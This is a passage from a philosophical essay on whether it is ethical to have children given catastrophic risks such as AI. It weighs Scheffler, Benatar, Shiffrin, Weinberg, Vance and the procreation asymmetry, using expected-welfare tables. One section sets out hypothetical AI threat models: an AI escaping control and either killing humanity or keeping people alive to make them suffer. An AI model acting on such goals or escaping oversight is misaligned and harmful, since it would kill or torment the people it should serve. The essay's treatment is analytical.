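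In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that they would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, since a cure might never be found and, if found, would help people only briefly. Political reform, new buildings and books written for future readers would also seem less worthwhile. He doubts that people would be as keen to have children who would die within a month of their parents.

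Part of this reaction would be grief for loved ones who die early. To exclude that grief, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody in that world has to die early, but James describes spreading apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds her description plausible. He argues that people don't treat it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die before very long, but would treat the absence of future strangers as one. He concludes that, in some ways, the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

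This challenges the reply that all lives end. Scheffler illustrates the difference with Alvy Singer, who in the film *Annie Hall* refuses at age nine to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years off. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his own natural death. People seem to need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after them. Scheffler also does not think that children could simply get used to being the last generation. He expects that from the beginning they would lack confidence in the value of what they did.

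Even so, Scheffler's argument applies much more to an adult's career than to a young child's happiness. He lists some things that would probably still matter in a world without a future, including relief from severe pain, friendship and perhaps games. If humanity is dying out, a Monopoly player still has just as much reason to buy a hotel, because the hotel never mattered outside the game. Friends, games and comfort when something hurts make up a large part of a seven-year-old's life. Scheffler worries that games might lose their appeal, because adults enjoy them as a rest from things that really matter. But children don't usually play to escape from serious projects.

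His examples also involve certain extinction, whereas in the running case humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. A medical researcher would probably be delighted to learn that her work had only a 10% chance of coming to nothing.

Scheffler mostly predicts how people would react, drawing partly on a novel. Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, asks how they ought to react. He describes Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, no one may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value the work less because the tradition of sculpture will die out. He accepts that intuitions differ. He thinks most people's projects mainly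 benefit people who already exist, and that those who lose a project aimed at the distant future could often find another just as meaningful.

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that people would recover from the shock and return to pursuits that still struck them as worthwhile. *How Climate Change Threatens Meaning in Life* (Blog of the APA, 2021) extends this reply to outdoor enthusiasts who are losing the places they love. *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* (Gray, 2017) also argues that value and meaning could survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

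A child's birthday party is much like Alice's sculpture. It is for the people who are there, and a catastrophe three years later doesn't make it worse. School is a harder case because children spend much of it preparing for adulthood, and some of that effort would be wasted if this child never reached it. Timmerman also allows that people may fittingly lament the end of humanity even if it makes nobody's life worse overall. Parents could grieve for everything their daughter never got to do without concluding that what she did was worthless.

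### Calculating the expected welfare

The running case makes it possible to check how much any of this matters. Let each good year count for one unit of welfare at any age, and leave the very bad life aside for a moment. The child's average lifespan then doubles as her expected welfare, and the chance of a short life supplies only 1 unit of it:

$$0.89 \times 80 + 0.10 \times 10 = 72.2$$

The dispute about the value of happiness before an extinction therefore affects the total by only one unit. If ten years of childhood cut short by extinction were worth nothing, the total would fall to 71.2.

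The calculation already includes the badness of the child's death, because it counts ten years of life instead of eighty, and on the deprivation account that difference is what she loses. Subtracting another seventy units for her death would count the loss twice. In the running case, this error would only lower the total to 65.2. But for a child certain to die at ten, it would turn a life worth 10 units into one worth minus 60, wrongly implying that a happy childhood is worse than no life at all.

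The very bad life has a 1% chance of occurring. If it is worth $-B$ units, expected welfare is $72.2 - 0.01B$, which reaches zero only when $B$ is 7,220. That life would have to be as bad as 7,220 good years are good. If it lasted 80 years, each year would have to be, on average, about ninety times as bad as a good year is good.

A more frightening case has a 50% chance of early death, a 10% chance of a very bad life, and a 40% chance of an ordinary one. The ordinary life contributes 32 units and the early death 5, for a total of 37, so the break-even point drops to 370. Spread over 80 years, this makes each bad year less than five times as bad as a good year is good. Many people would accept that severe and constant suffering is at least that bad, since they would give up more than five ordinary days to avoid one day of agony.

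| Chance of death at ten | Chance of a very bad life | Units from the other outcomes | How bad the very bad life must be to cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 72.9 | 72,920 |
| 10% | 1% | 72.2 | 7,220 |
| 50% | 1% | 44.2 | 4,420 |
| 10% | 10% | 65 | 650 |
| 50% | 10% | 37 | 370 |

Raising the chance of early death from 10% to 50% lowers the break-even point by less than half, while raising the chance of a very bad life from 1% to 10% lowers it by more than nine-tenths. Only suffering can make the expected welfare negative. Sudden extinction can't do so by itself, because even a child who was certain to die at ten would have ten good years. If the very bad life is worth minus 1,000 units, moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary life to the very bad one lowers expected welfare by 10.8 units, while moving ten percentage points to sudden early death lowers it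 by 7.

McMahan reaches a similar view without adding up units. He imagines a foetus that will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. If they do, it will have a few weeks of mild pleasure, some years that are neither good nor bad, and then months of intense suffering before it dies. He thinks the doctors ought not to treat it, and that there would be an equally strong reason not to create such an individual. On his account, the foetus loses little by dying now because it has almost no connection to its later self, but the later suffering still counts in full because someone will feel it. McMahan finds no general presumption against having children, because he argues that happiness can offset the suffering in ordinary lives. Whether that happiness also gives anyone a reason to create them is disputed separately.

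A reader could reject the calculation's assumptions. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture won't accept any finite value for $B$, and then even a tiny chance of torture is enough to decide against having the child. The average also combines several possible lives, though the child will live only one. If hers is very bad, the 89% chance she had of a good one won't comfort her, and expected welfare doesn't settle whether parents may take that gamble for her. Including even a 1% chance of living 1,000 good years instead of 80 would also add 9.2 units to the result.

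How an extinction happens also matters for the child who dies in it. Suppose she starves in a famine after a nuclear war, and her last year is ten times as bad as a good year is good. Her life then adds up to nine good units and ten bad ones, so it was just barely not worth living. The expected welfare in the running case falls only from 72.2 to 71.1, but now not every child who dies young has had a good life.

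### How likely a life of suffering is

Much depends on the chance of a very bad life, but nobody has a good estimate of it. People who worry about AI often call the worst outcomes *s-risks*, or suffering risks, meaning risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Max Daniel, who then worked for a research group that studies s-risks, argued in a 2017 talk that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Some people in online discussions of AI give s-risks as their main reason for not wanting children. Others in the same discussions are baffled by this reason because they think futures in which today's humans suffer terribly are very unlikely.

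Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Some definitions would count a future with a thousand copies of the present Earth as an s-risk because it would contain a thousand times as much suffering, even if most of the people in it were glad to be alive. Other s-risks involve suffering computer programs, or wild animals that humans take to other planets. A parent could think all of these fairly likely without expecting her own child to suffer in any of them. A child could also have a dreadful life under a cruel government without there being suffering on an astronomical scale.

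People who expect a hostile or indifferent AI to kill everyone quickly argue that this is the easiest way to remove a threat, and that the AI would gain nothing from cruelty. For torture to happen, somebody would have to build such an AI during the child's life, it would have to escape control, and it would then need some reason to keep people alive and hurt them. Others argue that a powerful AI could keep humans alive with almost no effort and might use them for experiments. Some people also fear a near miss, in which developers get an AI to care about humans but make a mistake about an important detail of what is good for them.

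It is more plausible that an AI would kill people quickly than make them suffer, because a quick death requires only that the AI be indifferent to them, whereas the other scenarios require it to have a particular use for suffering people or a particular error in its goals. But this reasoning covers only what an AI would do for its own purposes. People have run prisons, camps and slave plantations without AI, and a dictator with obedient AI could be much harder to overthrow than past dictators. For a child born now, such a dictatorship is probably more likely to cause a very bad life than experiments by an AI.

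## Testing whether the risk may be imposed on someone who cannot consent

A couple could accept that their daughter's expected welfare is high and still hesitate to have her. If things went badly, she would be the one living under a dictator, and they can't ask her beforehand whether she wants to take that chance. Several anti-natalist arguments begin with this worry. The best-known one relies only on the fact that every life contains some pain, so it would apply even if the child's future were certain.

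### Benatar's case against every life

Benatar's asymmetry argument has four premises:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

Benatar argues that when someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good, but if she never exists, the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad. He concludes that never existing is always better, so coming into existence always harms a person.

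He defends the odd pairing of premises 3 and 4 by arguing that it would explain two common judgments. Most people think there is a strong duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create a happy one. They are also sad about suffering in a distant country, but do not mourn the happiness missing from an uninhabited island. The philosopher David DeGrazia explains the first judgment less drastically, by saying that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to benefit them.

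In *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, Magnusson (2022) cites DeGrazia, Elizabeth Harman and other critics for the objection that Benatar switches between two kinds of value. The absence of pain can be good impersonally, but then the absence of pleasure is impersonally bad. If Benatar instead means good *for* someone, premise 3 has nobody to apply to. Benatar answers that he is judging by the interests of the person who would have existed, since she would have wanted to avoid the pain. But she would also have wanted the pleasure, so its absence is bad by the same test. Magnusson considers premises 3 and 4 incoherent together.

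Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a life contains 5 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. It is worth 4 units, while never existing scores 1 for the avoided pain and 0 for the missing pleasure, so the life is still better. Benatar's scoring counts each pain twice, once against living and once in favour of not living. Applying it to the very bad life in the running case halves the break-even point, from 7,220 units to 3,610. To reach that point over 80 years, each bad year would still have to be about 45 times as bad as a good year is good.

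To get from here to anti-natalism, Benatar needs every life to contain a great deal of pain compared with its pleasures. He argues for this in his quality-of-life argument, where he says that people overrate their lives because they remember the good parts more easily, adapt to bad conditions, and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. He thinks that once we correct for this, even the best lives are very bad, and it is wrong to start them.

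Harman and DeGrazia find this implausible. Weinberg (2016), in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, replies that everyone who judges the quality of human life is living one, and that no one has a more objective position from which to tell others they are mistaken. It is also strange to count adaptation as an error, because someone who has got used to a bad knee really does suffer less from it. Selective memory is a better point for Benatar, but he would need to show that it leads nearly everyone to mistake a life that is bad overall for a good one.

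### Shiffrin's gold bars

Seana Shiffrin put forward the main argument from consent in 1999, and she does not assume that life is bad. She imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who already have enough money. He can reach them only by plane, so he drops cubes of gold from the air, taking care not to hit anybody. Most of the islanders are pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky. The gold may well benefit Unlucky more than the broken arm harms him. Wealthy still seems to have done something wrong, whereas a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of a river has not.

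Shiffrin explains the difference by what the injury is for. The rescuer prevents a greater harm. Wealthy provides a *pure benefit*, a good that does not consist in preventing or removing a harm. She thinks it would be just as wrong to break a stranger's arm to give him a supernormal memory. Applied to having children, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose serious harm, or a risk of it, on people without their consent, unless this spares them a greater harm.
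2. Creating a child imposes serious harms on her, including pain, loss and eventually death.
3. She can't consent to this, and it spares her no greater harm, because otherwise she would not exist to suffer any.
4. So creating her is wrong in at least one respect.

Shiffrin holds that parents may have a child if they commit themselves to sharing or relieving the burdens the child will face. Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, doubts that this commitment helps, since compensation offered afterwards doesn't make the original harm permissible. He seems right about the gold, because Wealthy still shouldn't have dropped it even if he had promised in advance to pay every medical bill on the island.

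A more promising reply is that Unlucky already had a good life and could reasonably have wanted Wealthy to leave him alone, whereas a child has no earlier condition for her parents to disturb. Shiffrin answers part of this with the example of someone who hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to go off in seven years, and so violates the rights of children who do not exist yet. The example shows that we can wrong future people, but those children would have been fine without the bomb, just as Unlucky would have been fine without the gold. We can't tell from either example whether premise 1 still holds when the alternative is that the person never exists.

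But this reply cannot excuse everything parents might do. It is wrong to knowingly create a child for a short life of constant pain, even though she too has no earlier condition to compare it with and could not have had a better life. We still have to weigh the size and likelihood of the harms against what is good in the life, which Shiffrin's first premise does not allow.

### Presumed consent and parental authority

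Many parents would say their child would agree if asked. *Against Anti-natalism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes violating someone's consent from reasonably presuming it. For example, paramedics who find an unconscious man bleeding from a gash stitch him up and expect him to thank them later. Those of us who are glad our parents took the risk can expect our children to feel the same.

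The paramedics, however, are preventing a death. Singh accepts that we may presume consent to harms that avert worse ones, but not to harms that bring only pure benefits. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, follows Shiffrin in adding that the presumption is easiest to justify when the harm is minor and temporary and when we know something about the person's attitude to risk. Parents know nothing about the attitudes of a child they have not yet conceived. Vance also points out that being glad of an outcome is not the same as consenting to it. In an example he takes from Harman, a woman loves the child she conceived through rape and would not want a life without him, but this does not make the rape any more permissible.

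This is a good objection to treating later gladness as permission. Gladness can still be evidence that a risk was reasonable, since it shows how people who bore the risk weigh it. The evidence is weaker for a new danger, because nobody has yet lived through the catastrophe.

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, suggests that actual consent can be given by proxy. When patients can't decide for themselves, someone else consents for them, and for a child, doctors turn first to the parents. But the parents of a sick child are supposed to consider only the child's good, while a couple deciding whether to conceive usually want a baby very much. A hospital would be concerned about this conflict of interest. The couple's consent can't make a bad risk acceptable, so someone still has to judge the risk.

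Weinberg denies that the child has a right to be asked. She argues that children are not yet competent to run their own lives, so other people properly make decisions for them, including ones with lifelong effects. DeGrazia notes that parents may even impose hardships for the sake of pure benefits, as when they push a child to become an outstanding athlete or musician. Vance agrees that parents may make children eat vegetables and do homework, but thinks this authority does not extend to serious risks of severe, lasting harm. Weinberg also thinks that some risks are too great for parents to impose, but she and Vance disagree about whether the risks of ordinary life are among them.

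In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) reviews replies based on hypothetical consent, parental authority and compensation, along with attempts to reject the underlying principle. He finds them all less persuasive than they first appear and concludes that the argument still seriously challenges the permissibility of having children. This doesn't prove that having children is wrong, and his earlier paper helps identify what a proof would need.

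### From Russian roulette to essential interests

That earlier paper examines arguments based on the risk of great harm rather than the certainty of some harm. They all have the same form: it is wrong to impose a risk on others under certain conditions; having a child meets those conditions; so it is wrong to have a child. Magnusson considers three ways of specifying these conditions.

Benatar compares having a child to playing Russian roulette with the gun aimed at one's offspring. This suggests that it is wrong to impose a *catastrophic harm* on others without their consent when the harm is highly probable. Magnusson defines a catastrophic harm as one so great that we would question whether someone suffering it could have a worthwhile life. By "highly probable" he means something like the chance of being shot when one of six chambers is loaded, or about 17%. The rule has exceptions, such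 as a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient who will otherwise die. But the argument mostly fails when applied to having children, because most parents have good reason to think that their child's chance of suffering such a harm is far below 17%.

Benatar replies that up to half of men and a third of women develop cancer. Magnusson asks us to imagine a cancer patient offered a drug that would very probably cure him but would erase every memory of his family and friends. Many people would refuse it, which suggests that cancer is terrible but not bad enough to make a life worthless. The roulette argument then supports only a conditional conclusion, which applies to families facing famine, war or a devastating inherited disease, and might apply to a family facing a large enough danger from AI.

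The philosopher Matti Häyry argues that having a child is irrational and immoral if a bad outcome is a real possibility, even an improbable one. If a couple have no child, he reasons, the value for that child is zero, while if they have one, the value could be positive or negative. He considers it irrational to risk a negative result when zero is available. This applies *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considers it immoral because parents are gambling with someone else's life.

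Magnusson answers that maximin made sense in John Rawls's theory of justice because Rawls had people choose social institutions without knowing how likely they were to end up in any position. Parents usually know much more about the odds. The moral claim, if it bans every action that could end in disaster, also rules out driving, flying, surgery and love affairs. Häyry has since conceded that his conclusion may have been too categorical, and now offers the argument to people who share his caution and his low opinion of ordinary life.

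Magnusson's own candidate, which returns to Shiffrin, is that it is wrong to impose any risk of catastrophic harm on others without their consent unless doing so is necessary to advance their *essential interests*, such as staying alive, having enough to eat and being free from extreme pain. Suppose a button has a one in ten billion chance of giving a stranger a severe electric shock. Even at those odds, pressing it without a good reason would be wrong. Benatar could therefore admit that a terrible life is unlikely and still object that there is no proper reason for risking one. Creating a child never advances her essential interests, because if her parents don't create her, she has no interests for them to neglect.

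The answer therefore depends on whether essential interests are the only acceptable reason for imposing the risk. Magnusson doubts that they are, and gives two examples. In the first, a man may throw a live grenade back out of his window to save his family, although this endangers people in the street. In the second, the parents of a gifted girl, Aurora, put her through years of intensive musical training. She becomes a happy and successful pianist, but she might have ended up miserable and isolated, and she could have lived decently without the training.

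A drive to the beach is a better example than Aurora's case, because a miserable adolescence is rarely a catastrophe in Magnusson's sense. Parents who drive their two-year-old to the beach run a tiny risk of leaving her with a devastating brain injury, for a benefit she could easily do without, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong her. If they may do that, a small enough risk of catastrophe can be acceptable for the sake of a pure benefit. The case of the stranger and the button differs mainly in that nobody gains anything from pressing the button. Once pure benefits count, the probability of the harm matters again, and the argument no longer implies that every birth is wrong.

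### Vance's life-extension case

Vance argues that the probability is much higher than parents think. He imagines a world in which everyone drops dead at 40. A man called Barry discovers a gene-editing virus that would give people another 80 years on average, and he has no time to ask anybody before it spoils. He knows that a quarter of them will suffer something horrific as a result, such as multiple sclerosis or disabling pain, or will become murderers or rapists. He releases it at an airport. Vance thinks this is wrong even if most of the victims are better off overall, and that parents do the same thing. He lists the chances facing a child born in the United States:

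| What happens to the child | Vance's figure |
|---|---|
| Severe physical violence from a partner | 29% |
| Rape | 12% |
| Disabling chronic pain | 8.5% |
| Violent or sexual abuse in childhood | 6.75% |
| Suicide | 1.6% |
| A serious disease such as multiple sclerosis | 1.5% |
| Murder | 0.7% |
| Death before the age of five | 0.65% |

He adds 20.5 percentage points for harms the child may do to others, mostly violence against a partner, which brings the total to 81.2%. Allowing for overlap, he conservatively estimates that "at least 25%" of children will suffer something truly horrific.

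The 20.5 points don't belong in that estimate, because they concern what the child does, not what she suffers. Without them the total is 60.7%, which still isn't the probability of suffering at least one harm, since one person can appear in several rows. If the harms struck people independently, that probability would be about 49%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 29%, the figure for violence from a partner alone. So the 25% follows from his numbers, but it relies heavily on the partner violence row, which covers everything from painful hair-pulling to attacks with a knife, only some of which is horrific. Without that row, the probability lies between 12% and 32%, and is 28% if the harms are independent. They probably aren't, because people who suffer abuse as children are more likely to suffer it again.

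Other errors make the total too low. Vance's figure for diseases is the share of Americans who have one now. The share who will ever have one is higher, because some diseases, such as Parkinson's, usually start late in life. A total that mixes current rates with lifetime risks can't be exact. Still, the chance that an American child will someday suffer something dreadful is clearly not small, and Vance is right that prospective parents seldom think about it.

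This does not settle whether it is wrong to have her. Vance accepts that most of these people have lives worth living but argues that the lives were not worth starting, so he needs the double standard that Bayne rejects. He also thinks the comparison with Barry favours him, because Barry at least saves people from dying at 40, while parents only confer a pure benefit. But Barry's case differs from parenthood in an important way. He alters the people at the airport without asking, and much of what is disturbing about this is that they already had bodies and plans of their own and could have refused.

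Vance's fallback argument is that one should refrain from an action if it is unclear whether the action is permissible but clear that refraining is. For example, a junkyard worker should not crush a car if he thinks there is a 25% chance that a child has climbed into it. But the worker loses almost nothing by checking, whereas people who give up having children because it might be wrong can lose what they most want from life, so the two cases warrant different amounts of caution.

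### Causing harm and exposing someone to it

DeGrazia objects that parents only expose their children to most of the harms on such a list, rather than causing them, and that exposure is easier to justify. Parents also expose a child to harm when they let the child join the Scouts, play a team sport or walk alone to a friend's house. Vance answers that nobody would drop a daughter off at Girl Scouts knowing that one scout in eight would be raped, however good the Scouts were in other ways.

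Hereth and Ferrucci (2021), in *Here's not looking at you, kid*, argue that parents can be responsible for harms they do not cause if they could reasonably foresee them. For example, it would be wrong to create a person inside a burning room, no matter who started the fire. They conclude that all parents wrong their children, because broken bones and chest infections are foreseeable too.

The burning room example is convincing, and it applies to AI. If a company's AI system kills a child in 2035, her parents didn't kill her, and most of the blame belongs to the people who built the system. But if the parents knew about the danger when they conceived her, they can't say it had nothing to do with their decision. In the burning room, however, the harm is immediate and almost certain. A one in ten chance of catastrophe lies somewhere between that and the risk of a broken arm at seven, which is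 foreseeable but not a reason to stay childless. DeGrazia's distinction can raise the limit on the risk that parents may accept on a child's behalf, but it can't remove it.

### Weinberg's rule

Weinberg tries to say where the limit is. She regards having a child as a risk that parents impose for their own sake, because they want to raise someone, and she denies that it is a gift. In her view, existence is a condition for having benefits and burdens, not a benefit itself. She dedicates her book to her two sons, "those I forced into existence", and asks them to forgive her.

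Rivka Weinberg treats the choice as a conflict between prospective parents' interest in having children when they please and future children's interest in starting life in good conditions. Borrowing from Kant and Rawls, she looks for a rule that would be fair to the same person in both roles. Parents may impose a risk only if it would not be irrational for them to agree to be born facing it, in exchange for permission to have children under those same conditions. She adds the words "assuming that you will exist" to exclude any comparison with never being born. A second rule requires parents to want to raise, love and nurture the child.

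Under an earlier version of the rule, in *Procreative Justice*, the test was whether the prospective parent could rationally accept the same risk for herself. A woman of 32 already faces the same danger from AI as any baby, but if it kills her at 42, she will have had a childhood, a youth and perhaps a family. The later wording about birth is important because it requires her to imagine facing the risk from the start of her life.

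Weinberg applies the rule to couples in which both partners carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease. Each of their children has a 25% chance of a painful death at a very young age. She thinks it would be irrational to accept that risk in order to be allowed to have biological children. She says the same of a 25% risk of cystic fibrosis, whether or not the couple can screen embryos. In her view, a risk of colour-blindness or depression does not rule out having a child.

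Jensen, in a review of *The Risk of a Lifetime*, complains that Weinberg never explains why a 25% chance of inheriting a disease is too high and 5%, for example, is not. Judging the running case requires such a threshold. Weinberg gives no formula, but one way to approximate her exchange is to ask how much parenthood would have to add to a life to make up for the risk. A safe life of 80 good years is worth 80 units. The running case is worth 72.2, leaving aside the badness of the very bad life, which is a loss of 7.8 units. Only the 89% who grow up in ordinary conditions can benefit from parenthood, so it would have to be worth 7.8 divided by 0.89, or about nine good years, to each of them.

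| Chance of death at ten | Chance of a very bad life | Good years parenthood must be worth, if the very bad life counts as zero | The same, if the very bad life is worth minus 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 | 20 |
| 25% | 1% | 25 | 38 |
| 50% | 1% | 73 | 93 |
| 10% | 10% | 19 | 144 |

Plenty of people would give up nine years of their lives to have their children, and it is hard to call them irrational. Some would even give up 20. Almost nobody could rationally agree to 73, and 144 is more than a whole life. By the same method, a 25% chance of Tay-Sachs is equivalent to losing about 27 years, even without counting the child's pain. A 25% chance of sudden extinction is therefore close to a case that Weinberg rejects, while the running case is well below it. Weinberg's rule would clearly prohibit someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate from having children.

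Sudden death matters much more here than it did for expected welfare, where even a child certain to die at ten came out ahead. This is because we now assume that you will exist, so the natural comparison is between a risky birth and a safer one. That comparison makes sense for a Tay-Sachs carrier, because most children have parents who don't carry the gene. But when a danger threatens every child, nobody born in 2027 gets the safer birth, and if a rule prevented births that year, the children it was meant to protect would never exist. Weinberg could say that we should imagine being born in a safer decade, but it is doubtful that this comparison has the same force. If it doesn't, the first column of the table should count for less and the second for just as much as before.

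### What a new catastrophic risk adds

Benatar's asymmetry leads to the same conclusion about having children with or without AI. So do Häyry's original argument and the principle about essential interests, because an ordinary life already carries some risk of catastrophe. People who hold these views can't consistently give AI as their deciding reason.

Shiffrin takes a slightly different position, allowing parents to have a child if they commit to relieving the burdens the child will bear. A catastrophe that some people survive could kill the parents and leave the child to face it alone. When parents have died young in the past, relatives or neighbours have usually stepped in, but a disaster that killed most adults would kill most of them too. Extinction would not raise this problem, because no children would be left behind.

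Vance thinks that parenthood could become permissible if people made the world safe enough, so the amount of risk matters to him. If we accept his 25% risk of horrors for a child who lives an ordinary lifespan, and count both bad outcomes in the running case as horrors, the total risk rises to about 33%. This strengthens his case without changing his verdict. It changes the answer only for a reader whose limit for acceptable risk is between 25% and 33%, and such a reader has reason to check the row about violence from partners carefully before deciding.

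The roulette principle gives a sharper result, but the result depends on which harms count as catastrophic. If only the very bad life counts, the risk in the running case is 1%, and it would have to be about seventeen times higher to match one bullet in six chambers. If dying at ten also counts, the risk is 11%, and the chance of extinction would need to rise only to about 16%. A constant danger of 10% a decade would add up to more than 16% before the child turned eighteen, but the 2026 expert panel's estimates would not come near that level.

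Magnusson's definition leaves open whether a sudden death is a catastrophic harm. He defines such a harm as one that makes us doubt whether a life is worthwhile, which would not include the sudden end of ten happy years, yet he lists death among the catastrophic harms that a surgeon might cause. Death surely is one for the patient, because she would otherwise have gone on living. Aiming a gun at a living child likewise threatens to take away decades she could otherwise expect to live, but parents who conceive a child under the same odds take nothing from her that she would have had if they had not conceived her. The roulette comparison is therefore misleading for extinction, and the relevant figure is the 1%.

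People who think ordinary parenthood is permissible already accept some chance that a child's life will be very bad, and the 1% risk in the running case can be compared with that chance. Nobody has measured the ordinary chance. Suicide accounts for about 1.6% of American deaths, but this is a poor guide, since many of those people had lives worth living and many miserable people die of something else. If the ordinary chance is around 1% or 2%, the added 1% doubles it or raises it by half. A couple with a family history of severe depression may face an increase of that size, and few people think such couples are forbidden to have children. If the added chance of a life of suffering were 10%, it would be five to ten times the ordinary one, and a couple facing it would be much closer to the carriers whom Weinberg tells not to conceive.

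## Deciding what is owed to possible people

Suppose the couple in the running case decide not to have a child. They avoid a 1% chance that a daughter would have a very bad life, but they also give up an 89% chance that she would have eighty good years. Most people think avoiding the bad life is a moral reason for the decision, but far fewer think losing the good years is a moral reason against it, since nobody exists to miss them. These judgments make up the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that we have a moral reason not to create a miserable child but no corresponding reason to create a happy one. It concerns our reasons for creating whole lives, whereas Benatar's asymmetry concerns the value of absent pains and pleasures.

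The procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a moral reason not to create miserable people but no moral reason to create happy ones, is far more popular than anti-natalism. But it seems to imply anti-natalism, because every child has some chance of being miserable.

### Narveson's argument

The idea goes back to Jan Narveson (1967). *Utilitarianism and New Generations* answers a stock objection to utilitarianism, that it would oblige us to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that we have a utilitarian duty only when we can say whose happiness would change. He imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, and then annexes a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. Having a happy child raises the average in the same way. The people who already exist are no happier, and the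 child is not happier than she was before, because she did not exist.

Narveson argues that we have no duty to have a happy child, because she wouldn't be happier than she was before she existed. The same reasoning seems to permit having a miserable child, since she wouldn't be unhappier than before. Narveson replies that a duty to relieve suffering says, roughly, that if anyone is suffering, we should help. We can comply by helping, or because nobody is suffering, but we can break the duty only if somebody suffers. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child create a sufferer whose misery they could have prevented, whereas a couple who decline to have a happy child leave nobody unhelped.

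Narveson also pointed out that we have to keep our promises but don't have to make as many as possible. In 1973 he summed up his view by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people", a slogan that *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* quotes before arguing against it. McMahan named the asymmetry in 1981, and philosophers have been trying to justify it ever since.

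### Complaints, losses and promises

One common justification is that only people who exist at some time can have a complaint. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, discusses a precise version, the *Harm Minimization View*. On this view, a person's harm is how much better off she could have been if the agent had chosen differently, counting non-existence as zero. The agent should choose the option with the smallest total harm to everyone who exists. Creating a child whose life is worth minus 1 therefore does her one unit of harm, because she could have had zero, while not creating a happy child does that child no harm, because only people who exist are counted.

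The trouble starts when there are more than two options. In an example that Thomas takes from the philosopher Jacob Ross, Adam can live alone with a welfare of 10. He can also have a daughter, Eve, and either share a good life with her, at 20 each, or ruin his own life so that she has 100 and he has minus 200. Sharing a good life is clearly the best choice. But Eve could then complain that she might have had 80 more, while a childless Adam would have missed only 10, so under the rule he should stay childless. Eve surely can't reasonably demand her father's ruin, but a defender who gives this reply needs a separate theory of which complaints are reasonable.

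McMahan (2009) raises a more basic doubt in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*. If declining to create a happy child is bad for nobody, then declining to create a miserable one is good for nobody. A defender of the asymmetry might answer that the miserable child, if created, would have a complaint, and that this complaint is what matters. But a happy child would have just as much cause to be glad, and it is hard to see why possible complaints should count when possible gladness doesn't.

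Melinda Roberts tries to explain this with her theory, *variabilism*. She holds that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that a loss has moral weight only if the person exists in the outcome where she incurs it. In *Scholarship*, a page describing her publications, Roberts applies this to abortion. The loss has no moral significance if an early abortion means that a person never comes into existence, but it has full significance if a later abortion ends the life of someone who already exists. Similarly, a miserable child's loss counts against creating her because she exists in the outcome where she incurs it. A happy child who is never born incurs her loss only where she doesn't exist, so it has no moral weight.

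Variabilism gives the right answers for anyone who already accepts the asymmetry. But without an independent reason why losses should count only in outcomes where the person exists, it comes close to restating what Roberts wants to explain. McMahan would also deny that misery is a loss in the required sense, since he thinks existing can't be worse for someone than never existing. Variabilism may show that the asymmetry is consistent, but it gives people who doubt the asymmetry little reason to accept it.

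In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) develops the comparison with promises. If I promise to drive you to the airport, I have a reason to do it. I have no reason to make the promise just so that I can keep it, but it would be wrong to make it knowing that I would let you down. Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives are conditional in the same way. If a person exists, we have reason to make her life go well. A couple can satisfy this reason by having a happy child or no child, and they fail only if they have a child whose life goes badly. In his view, earlier theories failed because they treated well-being as something to promote by bringing more of it into the world.

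Frick's explanation is the best of these. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise it in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but they also consider it more plausible than its predecessors. However, Frick's explanation needs a standard for when a life goes well enough. If the standard is that the child should be as happy as possible, every parent fails it, because no life is perfect. Narveson used this point in 1967 to argue against any duty to make everyone as happy as possible. If the standard is only that the child's life should be worth living, parents can meet it, but Frick needs a further principle to explain why Parfit's fourteen-year-old should have waited to have a child.

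The comparison with promises has another weakness. There is no point in making promises merely to keep them, because a kept promise benefits only the people it concerns. But a child's happiness benefits the child. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Frick of equivocating when he distinguishes reasons that concern people from reasons that concern states of the world. This is a fair worry, since someone who wants to create a child because the child would enjoy being alive is thinking about the child and needn't care about the world's total happiness.

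### McMahan's weaker asymmetry

DeGrazia offers a simpler explanation, that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to benefit them. McMahan finds that this supports only what he calls the *Weak Asymmetry*. If creating a happy child benefits her, we still have at least a weak reason to create her.

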